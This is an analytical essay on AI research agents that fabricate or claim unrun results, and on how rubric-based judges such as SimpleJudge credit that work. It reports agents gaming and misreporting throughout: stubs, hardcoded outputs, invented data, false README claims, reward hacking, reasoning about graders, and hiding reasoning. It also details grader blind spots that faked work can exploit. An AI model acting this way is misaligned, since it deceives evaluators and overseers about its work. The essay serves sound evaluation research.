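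OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test in which models faced a difficult or impossible task. Sol, without the safeguards used in production, went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. The test measures whether a model stays within its permitted scope, so an agent could pass it and still write in a README that an experiment had succeeded when it had never run.

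False claims also turn up in ordinary work. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi lists failures described in Anthropic's system card for that model. In one, Claude said it was monitoring pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) when it was not. In another, it fabricated a verification. These are unrun claims in the sense used here, but a list of examples doesn't show how often they occur.

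Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 concludes that the model has no new concerning alignment properties. That could be true at almost any rate of reporting results from code that was never run, as long as earlier models had a similar rate. A general conclusion like this therefore can't replace a count.

Developers' own measurements may also be unreliable. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of the card's reassurance goes beyond its evidence. The author doubts that the behavioural metrics measure what they are meant to, and notes that the model may recognize when it is being tested and that the model judges are very similar. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, the published rates are too low.

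### Which figures measure payoff

Most of these figures measure frequency only. The table sets them beside whatever each source reports about scores.

| Source | What the auditors counted | Frequency | Evidence on payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohler and colleagues | Runs not classed as free of hardcoding | 42 of 335 | Lower mean grade, 2.55 against 3.03 |
| Chen and colleagues | Tasks with results from synthesized or placeholder data | 8 of 10 | None |
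| Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka | Runs that broke data rules | 10 of 312 | Seven highest scores |
| METR, on o3 | Attempts with reward hacking | 7 of 164 | Score well beyond experts if counted |
| *Section 4a*, on Mythos Preview | Hacks on impossible coding problems | 37.5% | None |

METR's comparison comes closest to measuring how much the hacks raise scores, because it applies two scoring rules to the same attempts, one that counts the hacks as successes and one that does not. The other two comparisons use different runs. In the flight-delay task, the violations almost certainly raised the scores, because the gap at the top is so large and the reason for it so clear. The half-grade gap in the social-science study could easily come from differences in the papers' difficulty.

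None of these comparisons involves a rubric with partial credit. Hardcoding was associated with lower grades where a program compared each number with a hidden original, and rule-breaking was associated with high scores where the forbidden data improved the program's predictions. In a rubric-graded replication, how much a stub or a claimed result from an unrun experiment raises the score depends on how often the judge wrongly passes it, which neither study measured.

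### Strategy, habit or error

An agent might submit faked work as a strategy, because it has worked out that the grader will give credit for it. It might also have a habit of producing complete-looking work, perhaps acquired in training, which it follows whether or not anyone is grading. Or it might make a mistake, such as forgetting to replace a placeholder. The score is equally wrong in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Better checking where fakes earn credit should deter an agent that fakes strategically, but it would only expose a habit. An agent that forgets things might just need a checklist.

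Chen and colleagues hypothesize that the coding agent in MLR-Bench prioritizes complete and apparently error-free output and has learned to get around failures with plausible results. The timing partly supports this, since an agent that writes a data generator just after a crash is unlikely to have done so by accident. However, programmers often use dummy data to test the rest of a program, and an agent might do this honestly and then lose track of it. Chen and colleagues leave open, in their classification of errors in the finished papers, whether such problems come from intentional fabrication or from limits in the model's reasoning.

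An agent's private reasoning can show that it didn't submit bad work by mistake. Taucher (2025), in *System card*, quotes a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 in which the model, asked to prove a theorem, concluded in its scratchpad that the theorem could not be true, then gave a plausible-looking proof without mentioning this. The quoted transcript doesn't show whether the model expected the proof to earn a better score, so it could have acted out of habit or to raise its score.

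If an agent's written reasoning discussed the grader, that would be evidence that it submitted such work strategically. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" for acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the evaluation result is supposed to mean. If an agent wrote that the judge would probably not open a certain file, and then put a stub in it, that would be oversight gaming. The absence of such reasoning is weaker evidence that the agent had no strategy, because a model may leave it out. OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

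Researchers could also vary how much credit a faked result can earn and see whether agents fake it more or less often. They might give agents the same task with different published rubric weights, or tell some agents that one experiment won't be graded. An agent that fakes results strategically should do so mostly where it can earn more credit, while one that does it out of habit should fake the ungraded experiment about as often as the graded ones. Forgotten placeholders should also appear in both graded and ungraded experiments.

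The social-science study offers weak evidence that its agents weren't set on maximizing their grades or making every table look complete. A guess could never get a lower cell grade than a blank, yet the agents produced usable numbers for only 80% of cells on average, from 66% for the least complete combination to 90% for the most complete. But the main task prompt doesn't describe the grading scale, and it asks the agents to focus on substance and accuracy, so they had no particular reason to think guessing would help.

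Telling agents not to cheat offers another test, because it should do little to prevent forgetfulness. The results are mixed. Fabrication persisted in MLR-Bench despite such an instruction, but *Chasing the Public Score* (2026), as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka summarize it, found that an explicit ban on using public test labels mostly stopped agents from exploiting them. The anti-hacking prompt cut Mythos Preview's hacking rate on impossible coding problems by almost half, which suggests that many of those hacks were under the model's control. It doesn't establish that they were strategic, since people can also suppress a habit when reminded of it. Opus 4.6's hacking rate on the computer-interface tasks was higher with the prompt than without it.

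An easier check would be to ask the agent, at the end of the same session, to list which results came from completed runs and which did not, and to tell it that the answer won't affect its score. If the list is accurate but the README is false, the agent had the correct information when asked. If the list repeats the false claims, the agent may have lost track of its own work or may be keeping its story consistent, and someone would have to read the transcript to tell which.

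## How well do judges tell finished work from claimed work?

How often judges pass faked work depends partly on what their instructions let them do with the files they read. PaperBench's judge, SimpleJudge (Starace et al.), grades each item in a separate call to a language model.

### One item in SimpleJudge

One of PaperBench's papers describes a reinforcement-learning method with a network that encodes reward functions. Its rubric has 437 items. One of them, a Code Development item, requires the encoder to sort each reward into 32 bins by rescaling it to between 0 and 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down. SimpleJudge grades it like this:

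1. A program collects the submission's source code, documentation and configuration files.
2. If they all fit into the model's input with 10,000 tokens (word fragments) to spare, the judge gets all of them. If not, the judge ranks the files by relevance to the item and gets at most the top ten.
3. The judge also receives the paper, any clarifications, reproduce.sh and some of the preceding rubric items, which are there only for context.
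4. It writes what a correct implementation should look like, then what it finds in the files, then a score of 0 or 1 with a reason.
5. A second model, GPT-4o, extracts the score from this answer.

The ranking in step 2 uses file names and folders, not file contents. A file called reward_bins.py would presumably rank high for this item, but one called compat.py might not, even if it replaces the binning function with an empty one when the program starts.

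The prompt then tells the judge that it has received every file in the submission, which is untrue when the ranking has dropped some. The instruction to fail anything missing still gives some protection against hidden stubs, because a judge that can't find a function's definition should fail the item. But the judge would also fail an item whose function is actually implemented in the eleventh file. The instruction wouldn't help with compat.py, because nothing would appear to be missing.

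The judge must be strict, but the prompt adds "do not check for things that are outside of your scope". Without this limit, a judge that noticed one broken function might fail every item for which it read that file, and the agent would lose credit many times for one fault.

But the same rule can leave a contradiction between two files unused. Suppose the README says that the encoder trained for a million steps, but train.py stops after one. A judge grading the binning item may see both files and should still pass the item, because the binning code is correct. The contradiction matters for the Execution item on training, which the judge grades in a new call, with a new selection of files and no notes from the earlier call. If that selection leaves out train.py, the judge has to rely on the README, reproduce.sh and the script's log output.

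SimpleJudge grades each of the 437 items separately, so catching an invented claim in the README on one item does not affect how it grades the others. A human examiner who caught such a claim would probably read the rest of the README more suspiciously.

### What the JudgeEval scores measure

Starace and colleagues tested SimpleJudge on a benchmark they call JudgeEval. It consists of partial replications of five papers, some written from scratch and some adapted from the original authors' code. People graded every item by hand, and the researchers compared each model's verdicts with theirs. The results are from 2025, and the models are now old:

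| Judge model | Cost per paper | F1, all items | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | $0 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

PaperBench uses o3-mini as the judge for its main results. An expert judge would cost about $1,200 per paper, based on the researchers' estimate of 12 hours at $100 an hour.

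F1 combines two rates. Precision, P, is the share of the judge's passes that are correct. Recall, R, is the share of truly met items that the judge passes. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and a perfect judge scores 1. The o3-mini judge did best on items that ask whether results agree with the paper and worst on items that ask whether code is correct.

An F1 score doesn't give the false-pass rate, the share of unmet items that the judge passes. Suppose a submission meets 40 of 100 items. A lenient judge passes 36 of the 40 met items and 24 of the 60 unmet ones. A stricter judge passes 27 of the met items and 8 of the unmet ones. Both have an F1 of 0.72, but the lenient judge's false-pass rate is 40% and the stricter judge's is 13%. Starace and colleagues don't report this rate for their judges.

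Even if they did, it would be a poor guide to faked work. In an ordinary unfinished replication, most unmet items presumably fail because the code is absent or plainly wrong. Absent code is easy to reject, but a stub looks much more like a finished implementation. The score of 0.94 on Result Match doesn't show that the judge can detect hardcoded results either. It shows that the judge is good at comparing results with the paper, and a number copied from the paper will match perfectly.

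### Testing a judge with deceptive submissions

Starace and colleagues call for future work that stress-tests judges with adversarial submissions, but they don't report such a test themselves. *PAPERBENCHX* reports a loosely similar test that used deliberately corrupted submissions, but it tested that benchmark's own graders, not SimpleJudge.

JudgeEval would be a good starting point for a direct test. A researcher could take a function that human graders passed, delete its body but keep its name and description, and have the judge grade the rubric item again. Any pass would now be false. If the judge passed 20 of 200 such stubs, the false-pass rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 15%. Repeating the test with the stub moved to another file, or with a false statement in the README that the function works, would show whether either change raises that rate.

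### Fabrication in AutoResearchEval

Better evidence about judges comes from a set of runs that do contain fabrication, though the agents were doing new research, not replicating papers. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoResearchEval, a benchmark of 100 tasks based on published science in seven fields. Each task describes what earlier work had established and what remained unresolved, but not what the published paper found. In 70 of the tasks, nothing in the environment measures the agent's progress, while the other 30 have a numerical target. Eight combinations of model and agent software tried every task once, for a total of 800 runs averaging 92 steps each.

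Experts read complete runs, noted whatever went wrong and grouped their notes into 45 failure patterns. A judge agent then looked for these patterns in all 800 runs and recorded 12,712 occurrences, or about 16 per run. These are the patterns most relevant to claimed work:

| Failure pattern | How often the judge found it |
|---|---|
| The agent identifies a serious flaw in its own work but doesn't fix it | 82.5% of runs |
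| The conclusion doesn't follow from what the agent did | 77.5% of runs |
| The code differs from the method described | 72.1% of runs |
| A claim can't be traced to any code or log | 60.5% of runs |
| Invented sources, or data of unknown origin | 13% to 61% of runs, depending on the system |
| Invented results | 3% to 36% of runs, depending on the system |

Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 invented results least often, and Qwen3.7-Max most often. Fei and colleagues found that the strongest systems invented results much less often than the others, but all eight made unsupported claims about equally often.

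They group the last two patterns with a third, in which the agent invents citations or experimental steps while writing the report. Subtracting the other patterns from their totals leaves roughly 645 occurrences for these three, about 5% of all occurrences. Each pattern counts at most once per run, so if the judge was right, at least 215 of the 800 runs (27%) contain one or more of the three.

The broader patterns also include some work that would count as farming in a replication. One agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash claimed to have used an advanced calculation from gravitational physics, but its code used a simple polynomial with hardcoded coefficients. An agent that changed its method for a good reason and forgot to update the report would fit the same pattern, so the 72.1% does not measure how often agents faked work.

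The counts may also be too high. The judge's instructions set a standard of 25 to 40 distinct issues per run, which could lead it to keep looking after it runs out of clear faults. To guard against this, each issue needs evidence that a reader can check, such as a line number or an exact value.

### Reading the transcript or the files

Fei and colleagues checked their judge against human labels on 50 of the runs. They also tried a simpler judge, which received only the transcript and answered in a single call.

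| Agreement with the experts | Single call on the transcript | Agent with access to the files |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.6% | 92.1% |
| Precision | 70.2% | 85.4% |
| Recall | 63.5% | 80.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.53 | 0.75 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It is more informative than accuracy here because most patterns are absent from most runs. The figures in the table imply that the experts found any given pattern in about a quarter of the labelled runs, so a judge that never reported a failure would still be about 76% accurate.

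Recall here is measured on faults rather than passes, so the judge with only the transcript missed 36.5% of the faults that the experts found, and the judge with the files missed 19.3%. A missed fault is similar to a false pass, so these miss rates are closer to the rate that matters for farming than anything in JudgeEval. But they are averages over all 45 patterns, and Fei and colleagues don't report agreement for each one, so the miss rate for fabrication alone could be higher or lower.

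Both judges used Claude Opus 5, so a better model can't explain the difference. But besides having the files, the second judge worked through a structured rubric, could run code, had up to 90 turns and normally 90 minutes, and had to redo any analysis that an automatic checker rejected. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the files from the effect of these other advantages.

Agreement is likely to be somewhat worse on new runs, for two reasons. The experts had refined the definitions on these same 50 runs, over five rounds, until their agreement with one another reached a kappa of 0.85. The judge's precision and recall also suggest that it reported only about 10 patterns per run in this sample, compared with 16 per run overall. The sample may have contained unusually good runs, or the judge may have reported faults more readily in other runs.

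### The validation step that never happened

One run shows what a grader can miss by reading only the report. The agent, running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared two historical texts on heredity and environment. It reported that, as a robustness check, it had catalogued every explicit comment on environment in the first text (30) and every claim about heredity in the second (14). It presented this catalogue as a separate confirmation of the main analysis.

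Fei and colleagues found no such catalogue in the code, only two short lists of features, 10 for one text and 11 for the other, with scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 that the agent itself had assigned. The numbers 30 and 14 didn't come from any file. The report also said that the agent had analysed both texts in full, although the downloaded text broke off partway.

The benchmark's more lenient judge gave this run 1.0, the highest possible score, on every dimension. It scored the run's conclusions without comparing the report with the code. The agent never ran the check it claimed to have run, and searching the agent's folder was enough to show this.

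Runs with fabricated data didn't always score high. In another run, MiniMax M3 was combining results from several animal-feeding trials when its web tool returned a message that one paper's data were in images it couldn't read. The agent filled in the missing averages from assumed baselines and reported confidence intervals based on them. The run scored 0.21, but the lenient judge may not have noticed the invented data, since a wrong conclusion would also lower the score.

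### Tracing, constants and changed inputs

Tracing each reported number back to a logged run can expose a result the agent never measured, without a new experiment. In one AutoResearchEval run, GPT-5 mini reported that removing half the connections in a small neural network cut its energy use to about 596 picojoules. In the results file, the figure for the reduced network was 1,191.4 picojoules, the same as for the full one. The agent had halved the figure in its report, assuming that the hardware would skip the missing connections.

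Tracing is possible only if the records exist. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 research systems and found code releases for 83% of them, but random seeds or execution traces for only 38%. A benchmark that runs the agents itself can keep the logs, so missing records are mostly a problem for outside reviewers.

A judge can trace a result all the way back to its source and still end at a program that didn't compute it. In an AutoResearchEval task on quantum error correction, the agent had to search for the settings that minimized errors. Its run.py contained a real search, but by default it skipped the search and wrote out a stored answer, and the graders never changed that default. A comment in the code disclosed this, and the agent may have found the answer with that search in an earlier session. But a judge tracing the output would find a successful run of a plausible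 program, and would have to work out which branch had executed.

An audit for constants, like the one by Kohler and colleagues, should find that stored answer. It costs little, because it needs no rerun and a small model can do the reading. But honest programs are full of constants, such as learning rates, and not every faked result is a typed-in number. Another AutoResearchEval task asked for a model that learned to solve equations from examples. For one equation the agent submitted this line, taken from a solution in the task's README, and never read the training data:

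```python
pred = np.sin(np.pi * X_test)
```

The line computes its output from a formula, so a search for suspicious numbers could easily miss it. Fei and colleagues report that this submission had almost no error and that their evaluation marked it invalid.

Rerunning the program with changed inputs should expose both tricks. If the grader supplied examples from a different equation, the program would return the same sine curve. If the grader changed the noise in the quantum task so that other settings were best, run.py would still write out the old ones. Each change requires another full run, and someone who understands the experiment has to choose a change that ought to affect the result. Changing only the random seed is easier but less reliable, because a program that does the work but sets its own seed would give identical results each time, and a program that returns a constant could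 add a little random noise to it.

### Evidence records in the Paper-replication workflow

A grader can also require the agent to keep evidence as it works. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) built a workflow, Paper-replication, that does this. They write that agents given only a prompt often stop partway, and may count a figure as a success even if they copied it from the paper or drew it to match without using the paper's method.

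The workflow makes the agent list every result it intends to reproduce. Before the agent can mark a result as matched, it needs five things on file:

- the output itself
- a record of the run that produced it, including the command, the times, any errors and whether the run succeeded
- links from the output to the code, settings, random seed and passages of the paper behind it
- a comparison with the paper's result, under a rule that the agent wrote down before judging the output
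- the place where the result appears in the final report

The workflow also stores file hashes, short fingerprints that change if a file's contents change. If the agent edits the code after recording a result, the hash no longer matches. Checks also compare hashes of the agent's figures with those of the paper's figures and reject exact copies. A resized or recoloured copy would have a different hash and could get through, although Hans and Bilionis saw no such reuse. Failed runs stay on record, so the agent can't hide them and present a later attempt as its first.

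The workflow ran three times on each of four papers. All 12 runs passed the final check, with all 158 listed results marked as matched, so the experiment provides no evidence about how well the checks reject bad work. The agents also chose which results to list and what counted as a match, and both choices varied between runs on the same paper.

The checks establish that the records are complete and consistent with one another, but not that they are true. A script that prints a typed-in accuracy would produce a genuine run record with a valid fingerprint. To pass, the agent would also have to invent a link between that script and the paper's method, which makes faking more work and leaves a specific false statement for an auditor to find. Hans and Bilionis treat a passed check as recorded evidence, not as proof that the implementation is the only one consistent with the paper.

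| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing numbers to logged runs | The number came from a recorded run | A program that outputs a stored answer | Complete logs and a judge that can search them |
| Auditing code for constants | No obvious typed-in result | Formulas, invented data, values loaded from files | One reading of all the code |
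| Rerunning with changed inputs | The output depends on the input | A real computation of the wrong quantity | A full run for each change |
| Requiring evidence records | Each result has a linked run, source and comparison | Complete but false records | The agent's time during the task |
| Grading code without running it | The code looks correct | Code that fails, or that never ran | About $10 per paper in PaperBench Code-Dev |

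### Rubrics that grade code without running it

PaperBench Code-Dev, in the last row of the table, has no items that a false claim about a run could satisfy, but its whole score comes from the item type that SimpleJudge grades least accurately.

In the quantum submission, an item asking for code that searches the possible settings should pass, since the search function exists and appears correct. That pass would be accurate, but the score would not show that the search never ran. The polynomial labeled with the name of an advanced calculation is harder to grade with such a rubric, because the judge would have no output to compare and would have to recognize from the formula alone that it is not the paper's method.

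In 2025, a more expensive judge was little better at telling finished work from claimed work. Grading with o1 cost more than 12 times as much as grading with o3-mini, but raised F1 on code items only from 0.72 to 0.74, a gap that Starace and colleagues say may be noise.

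## Does splitting the task into more items make farming pay more?

Splitting a task into smaller items doesn't by itself raise the average score of faked work. Suppose a rubric has n items of equal weight, an agent fakes all of them, and the judge wrongly passes each one with probability f, independently of the others. The agent's score then has

mean = f

variance = f(1 − f) / n

The number of items affects only the variance. With f = 0.3, the agent can expect 30% from a rubric of any length, but luck matters much less on a long one:

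| Items | Expected score | Standard deviation | Chance of 20% or more | Chance of 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.46 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 30% | 0.14 | 85% | 15% |
| 100 | 30% | 0.046 | 99% | 0.002% |

Splitting the task into more items makes the score from farming partial credit vary less. This helps an agent that needs only a low score but hurts one that needs a high score and can't do the work.

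Real judges' errors are unlikely to be independent, since a README that fools the judge on one item may fool it on the next. If the errors on any two items have correlation ρ, the variance is f(1 − f)(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With ρ = 0.2 and a hundred items, the mean is still 30%, but the standard deviation is 0.21 instead of 0.046, and further splitting barely lowers it.

When items differ, the expected score of a fully faked submission is the sum of s·f over all items, where s is an item's share of the total score and f is its chance of a false pass. Splitting therefore raises the expected score only if the pieces are easier to fake than the whole was, or if the easily faked pieces end up with a larger share of the total score.

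### Are smaller items easier to fake?

Large items often ask for several things, and splitting them up can increase the credit that stubs receive. Suppose one item requires a data loader, a training loop and an evaluation script, all three are stubs, and the judge misses each stub half the time. If the judge checks all three parts and its errors are independent, it passes the item 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. If the item is split into three with the same total credit, the stubs receive 50% of that credit on average, up from 12.5%.

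This assumes that the judge checks every part of the large item. A judge that skims a long requirement and decides from one part would pass the stubs half the time in either case. Some evidence suggests that judges do better with small questions. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites work that made automatic evaluators more reliable by splitting an evaluation into yes-or-no checklist items. Starace and colleagues also give easier grading as one reason for PaperBench's small items. If smaller items make the judge more accurate on stubs too, f falls and splitting reduces the credit gained from farming. But a judge that grades ordinary answers more accurately may not do the same for work designed to look finished.

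Items can also become so small that a stub meets them. "A function named f1_score exists" and "the function takes predictions and labels" are precise items, but neither requires the function to compute a score, so a judge is correct to pass both for an empty function.

Mehta, Panavas and colleagues at Surge AI, a data company whose experts write rubrics for testing and training models, warn against this kind of splitting in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026). The usual advice is that each criterion should test one thing, but they argue that following it literally makes the score less informative. They recommend using the smallest unit that is still meaningful, which they call "maximum viable atomicity", partly to avoid giving partial credit to answers that are confidently wrong.

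Their procedure for checking a criterion would also help find items that are too small. The writer grades a reference answer by hand and checks that the judge agrees, then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. In one case, a criterion told the model to avoid alliteration in a poem, and the judge objected to "his heart", so the writer had to define alliteration more precisely. For a replication rubric, the writer could delete the body of a function. If an item still passes, either the judge missed the deletion or the item never required the body.

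### Item counts and weights in PaperBench

Splitting could also shift more of the score to items that are easy to fake, depending on how the rubric assigns weights. Suppose a rubric has one code item and one result item, each worth half the score, with false-pass chances of 0.5 and 0.1. A submission that fakes both has an expected score of 30%. If the rubric's writer splits the code item into nine and weights all ten items equally, code is worth 90% of the score and the same submission's expected score rises to 46%. In a tree-structured rubric, the nine items can share the original code item's weight, which keeps the expected score at 30%.

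A similar problem arises when developers train models to write programs and reward them for the share of tests passed. *Beyond Binary* (2026) treats this reward as a special case in which all tests have equal weight, and argues that the weights should reflect differences in difficulty. With equal weights, a program can earn most of the reward by passing easy tests if there are enough of them.

PaperBench organizes each rubric as a tree, so item counts are a poor guide to how credit is distributed. Each of the 20 papers also counts for 5% of the final score, however many items its rubric has. The longest rubric, for a paper on training neural networks to solve physics equations, has 1,963 items, of which 1,815 are for Execution. The shortest has 69, so its average item is worth about 28 times as much as the average item in the longest.

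The last column below gives each type's share within a rubric, averaged over the 20 rubrics so that every paper counts equally.

| Item type | Items | Share of all items | Average share within a paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Development | 3,674 | 44% | 53% |
| Execution | 4,076 | 49% | 33% |
| Result Match | 566 | 7% | 14% |

These percentages are still not shares of the score, because they ignore the weights inside each tree. But the 53% for code is close to the roughly 56% implied by the 2025 scores. The mix of items also varies widely between papers. In one rubric, 872 of the 921 items are for code, while in another, 71 of the 172 are for results. An agent that can fake only code would score much higher on the first, unless the weights offset the difference.

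### Grading whole branches at once

Starace and colleagues ran a small test of coarser grading, mainly to save money. They merged all the requirements in each branch below a chosen depth of the tree into one item by joining their text. The judge then gave each merged item a score between 0 and 1, instead of passing or failing each requirement.

Collapsing the rubric tree at depth 3 cut the cost of grading to a tenth and gave a total score close to the full rubric's. However, Starace and colleagues tested this on only one submission, for a paper whose rubric has 361 items, and graded it three times at each depth. They call the results preliminary and say they also saw cases where the method performed badly.

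The test suggests that a judge may be able to reach roughly the same total without hundreds of separate verdicts. It is not evidence about farming, because two methods that agree on an ordinary submission can still disagree on a folder of stubs. The coarser method also awards partial credit, because a judge that finds half of a branch convincing can give it 0.5.

Starace and colleagues expect small items to become less necessary as judges improve, because a more reliable judge can grade broader requirements. They leave the trade-off between detailed requirements and trust in the judge to future work.

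### Cheap points for missing advice

Another weakness of additive scoring is that several easy items can make up for a missing important one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests what happens when a model learns from such a score. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to answer medical questions. In this method, a model makes many attempts, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. A judge checked each answer against roughly 30 criteria, and the reward was the sum of the weights of the criteria the answer met, divided by the total positive weight.

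The researchers then scored the models on two measures. Rubric coverage uses detailed, case-specific criteria from HealthBench, a public medical benchmark, that resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness uses separate physician-written criteria that were never used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. The 4B model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8B model's appropriateness also fell, from 62.5 to 29.5.

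After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, assigned both scores, so its preferences could partly explain the fall. Its verdicts agreed with physicians' labels almost as well as physicians' verdicts did (balanced F1 of 0.62 versus 0.65). Two judge models also compared pairs of medical answers without a rubric. Excluding ties and inconsistent choices, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%.

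The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how much the reward changed on a 100-point scale. They scored the criteria separately, then scored the same criteria in groups where all of them had to be met.

| Edit to the answer | Criteria scored separately | Same criteria in groups |
|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 |
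| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 |

Paraphrasing changed the reward by about a point, so changes of that size mean little. Merely naming an item raised the reward by much more, while removing the most important advice barely lowered it. An answer could therefore score higher after losing that advice if it also named one more condition or test. Grouping removed the gain from naming but did not increase the penalty for the missing advice.

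### How all-or-nothing groups change the incentive

The paper's proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the items in each checklist into two to five groups by stage of the task. In one example about a car accident, 32 items became four groups: recognizing an emergency, explaining possible causes, describing the tests a doctor would run, and communicating clearly. A group earns credit only if every item in it passes.

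Let q(i) be 1 if the answer complies with item i and 0 if it doesn't. For an item that describes a fault, complying means avoiding the fault. The credit for group k is the product of q(i) over its items, and the group's weight is the sum of the items' weights, ignoring minus signs:

S(k) = Π q(i)

W(k) = Σ |w(i)|

R = Σ W(k) · S(k) / Σ W(k)

One failed item makes the product zero, so nothing else in the group can make up for it. The final reward R is still a weighted sum, but of groups instead of single items. In the full method, a language model also rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause, such as "the group fails if the answer delays urgent care". The judge then gives one verdict for the whole description.

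The value of improving at one item now depends on the rest of its group. If item i passes with probability p(i), independently of the others, then

∂E[R] / ∂p(i) = (W(k) / Σ W) · Π p(j)

where the sum covers all groups and the product covers the other items j in group k. Suppose four equal items form a group that carries half of the total weight. Under additive scoring, raising one item's chance of passing from 0 to 1 is always worth 12.5 points. In the group, it is worth only about 1.4 points if the other three each pass with probability 0.3, but it is worth the full 50 if they are certain to pass.

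Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without changing the wording of any criterion. These are the results for the 4B model, averaged over three training runs for each trained version:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Additive | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Additive, answers limited to half the length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
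| Additive, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit within groups | 36.3 | 35.1 |

The new weights tripled the value of critical criteria and removed the credit for formatting and duplicates, but appropriateness didn't improve. Shorter answers didn't help much either. Giving important items more weight in a replication rubric may therefore not discourage agents from pursuing easy ones.

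Partial credit within groups worked about as well as ProRubric, and so did an overall score from a judge that had read the whole checklist, so the results don't show that a group has to be all-or-nothing. In all three, the judge considers several criteria together instead of scoring each one alone and adding up the results. ProRubric also left appropriateness well below the untrained model's 54.1. It still adds up the group scores, so a model can gain by adding material to satisfy another group, and the trained model's answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

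### From medical answers to code repositories

These experiments used single text answers, which are shorter than a replication's code and logs, so applying the results to agent work is an inference. Naming a medical test without discussing it resembles writing a function with the right name and no body, because both give the judge something recognizable in place of the work. But a long medical answer can also do harm by burying urgent advice, while extra correct code doesn't make the rest of a replication less correct. The large fall in appropriateness is therefore not a good basis for predicting replication scores.

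The wording of the items may also matter as much as their number. In the same paper's science questions, the criteria required substantive steps, such as deriving a threshold energy from a given physical quantity. Naming an item changed the reward by −0.8 points on average, and 195 of 300 edits didn't change it at all. PaperBench's code items require correct implementations, so they are closer to these science criteria than to a list of things to mention.

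The science rubrics were also much shorter, with about 7.5 criteria per question compared with 27 to 32 in the other subjects. That fits the idea that large items are harder to satisfy by just naming something. But the subjects differed as well as the rubrics, and the researchers say they can't separate the two effects. A better test would be to grade the same stubs for the same task against two rubrics, one with many small items and one with a few substantive ones.

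### The twelve-item example in two groups

Now suppose that each of the two experiments in the invented twelve-item example is an all-or-nothing group worth half the score. With the same assumed chances of a false pass (0.5 for each of the three code items, 0.2 for each of the two execution items and 0.1 for the result item) and independent errors, the judge passes a group made only of stubs with probability

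0.5³ × 0.2² × 0.1 = 0.0005

or 0.05%. If its errors coincide as much as possible, the group passes whenever the result item does, which is 10% of the time.

| Submission | Additive scoring | Groups, independent errors | Groups, errors coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubs for both experiments | 33% | 0.05% | up to 10% |
| One experiment finished, the other untouched | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One experiment finished, stubs for the other | 67% | 50.03% | up to 55% |
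| All code correct, nothing run | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The real figure for stubs would probably be between the two extremes, because the same false log can mislead the judge about both execution and results. Even at 10%, stubs earn less than a third of what they earned under additive scoring. An agent that has finished one experiment also gains much less by faking the other.

Grouping items, however, increases the expected gain from faking the last missing piece. Suppose an agent has finished the first experiment and everything in the second except the result. It scores 92% under additive scoring and 50% with groups. If the judge passes a faked result 10% of the time, the expected gain from faking it is 0.8 points under additive scoring and 5 points with groups.

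The assumed 10% pass rate may be far too low for a hardcoded number in PaperBench, since the judge can't see the source code when it grades a result. If such a number passed 90% of the time, faking it would add 7.5 points under additive scoring and 45 points with groups. An evaluator who groups items therefore needs to check the final results especially carefully. Letting the judge see the code and results together would help, and grading an all-or-nothing group is a natural time to do that.

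### What groups cost honest agents

The agent that wrote all the code but ran none of it falls from 50% to zero, although it earned its credit honestly. That may not matter to someone who needs a replicated result, but someone comparing two early attempts loses useful information.

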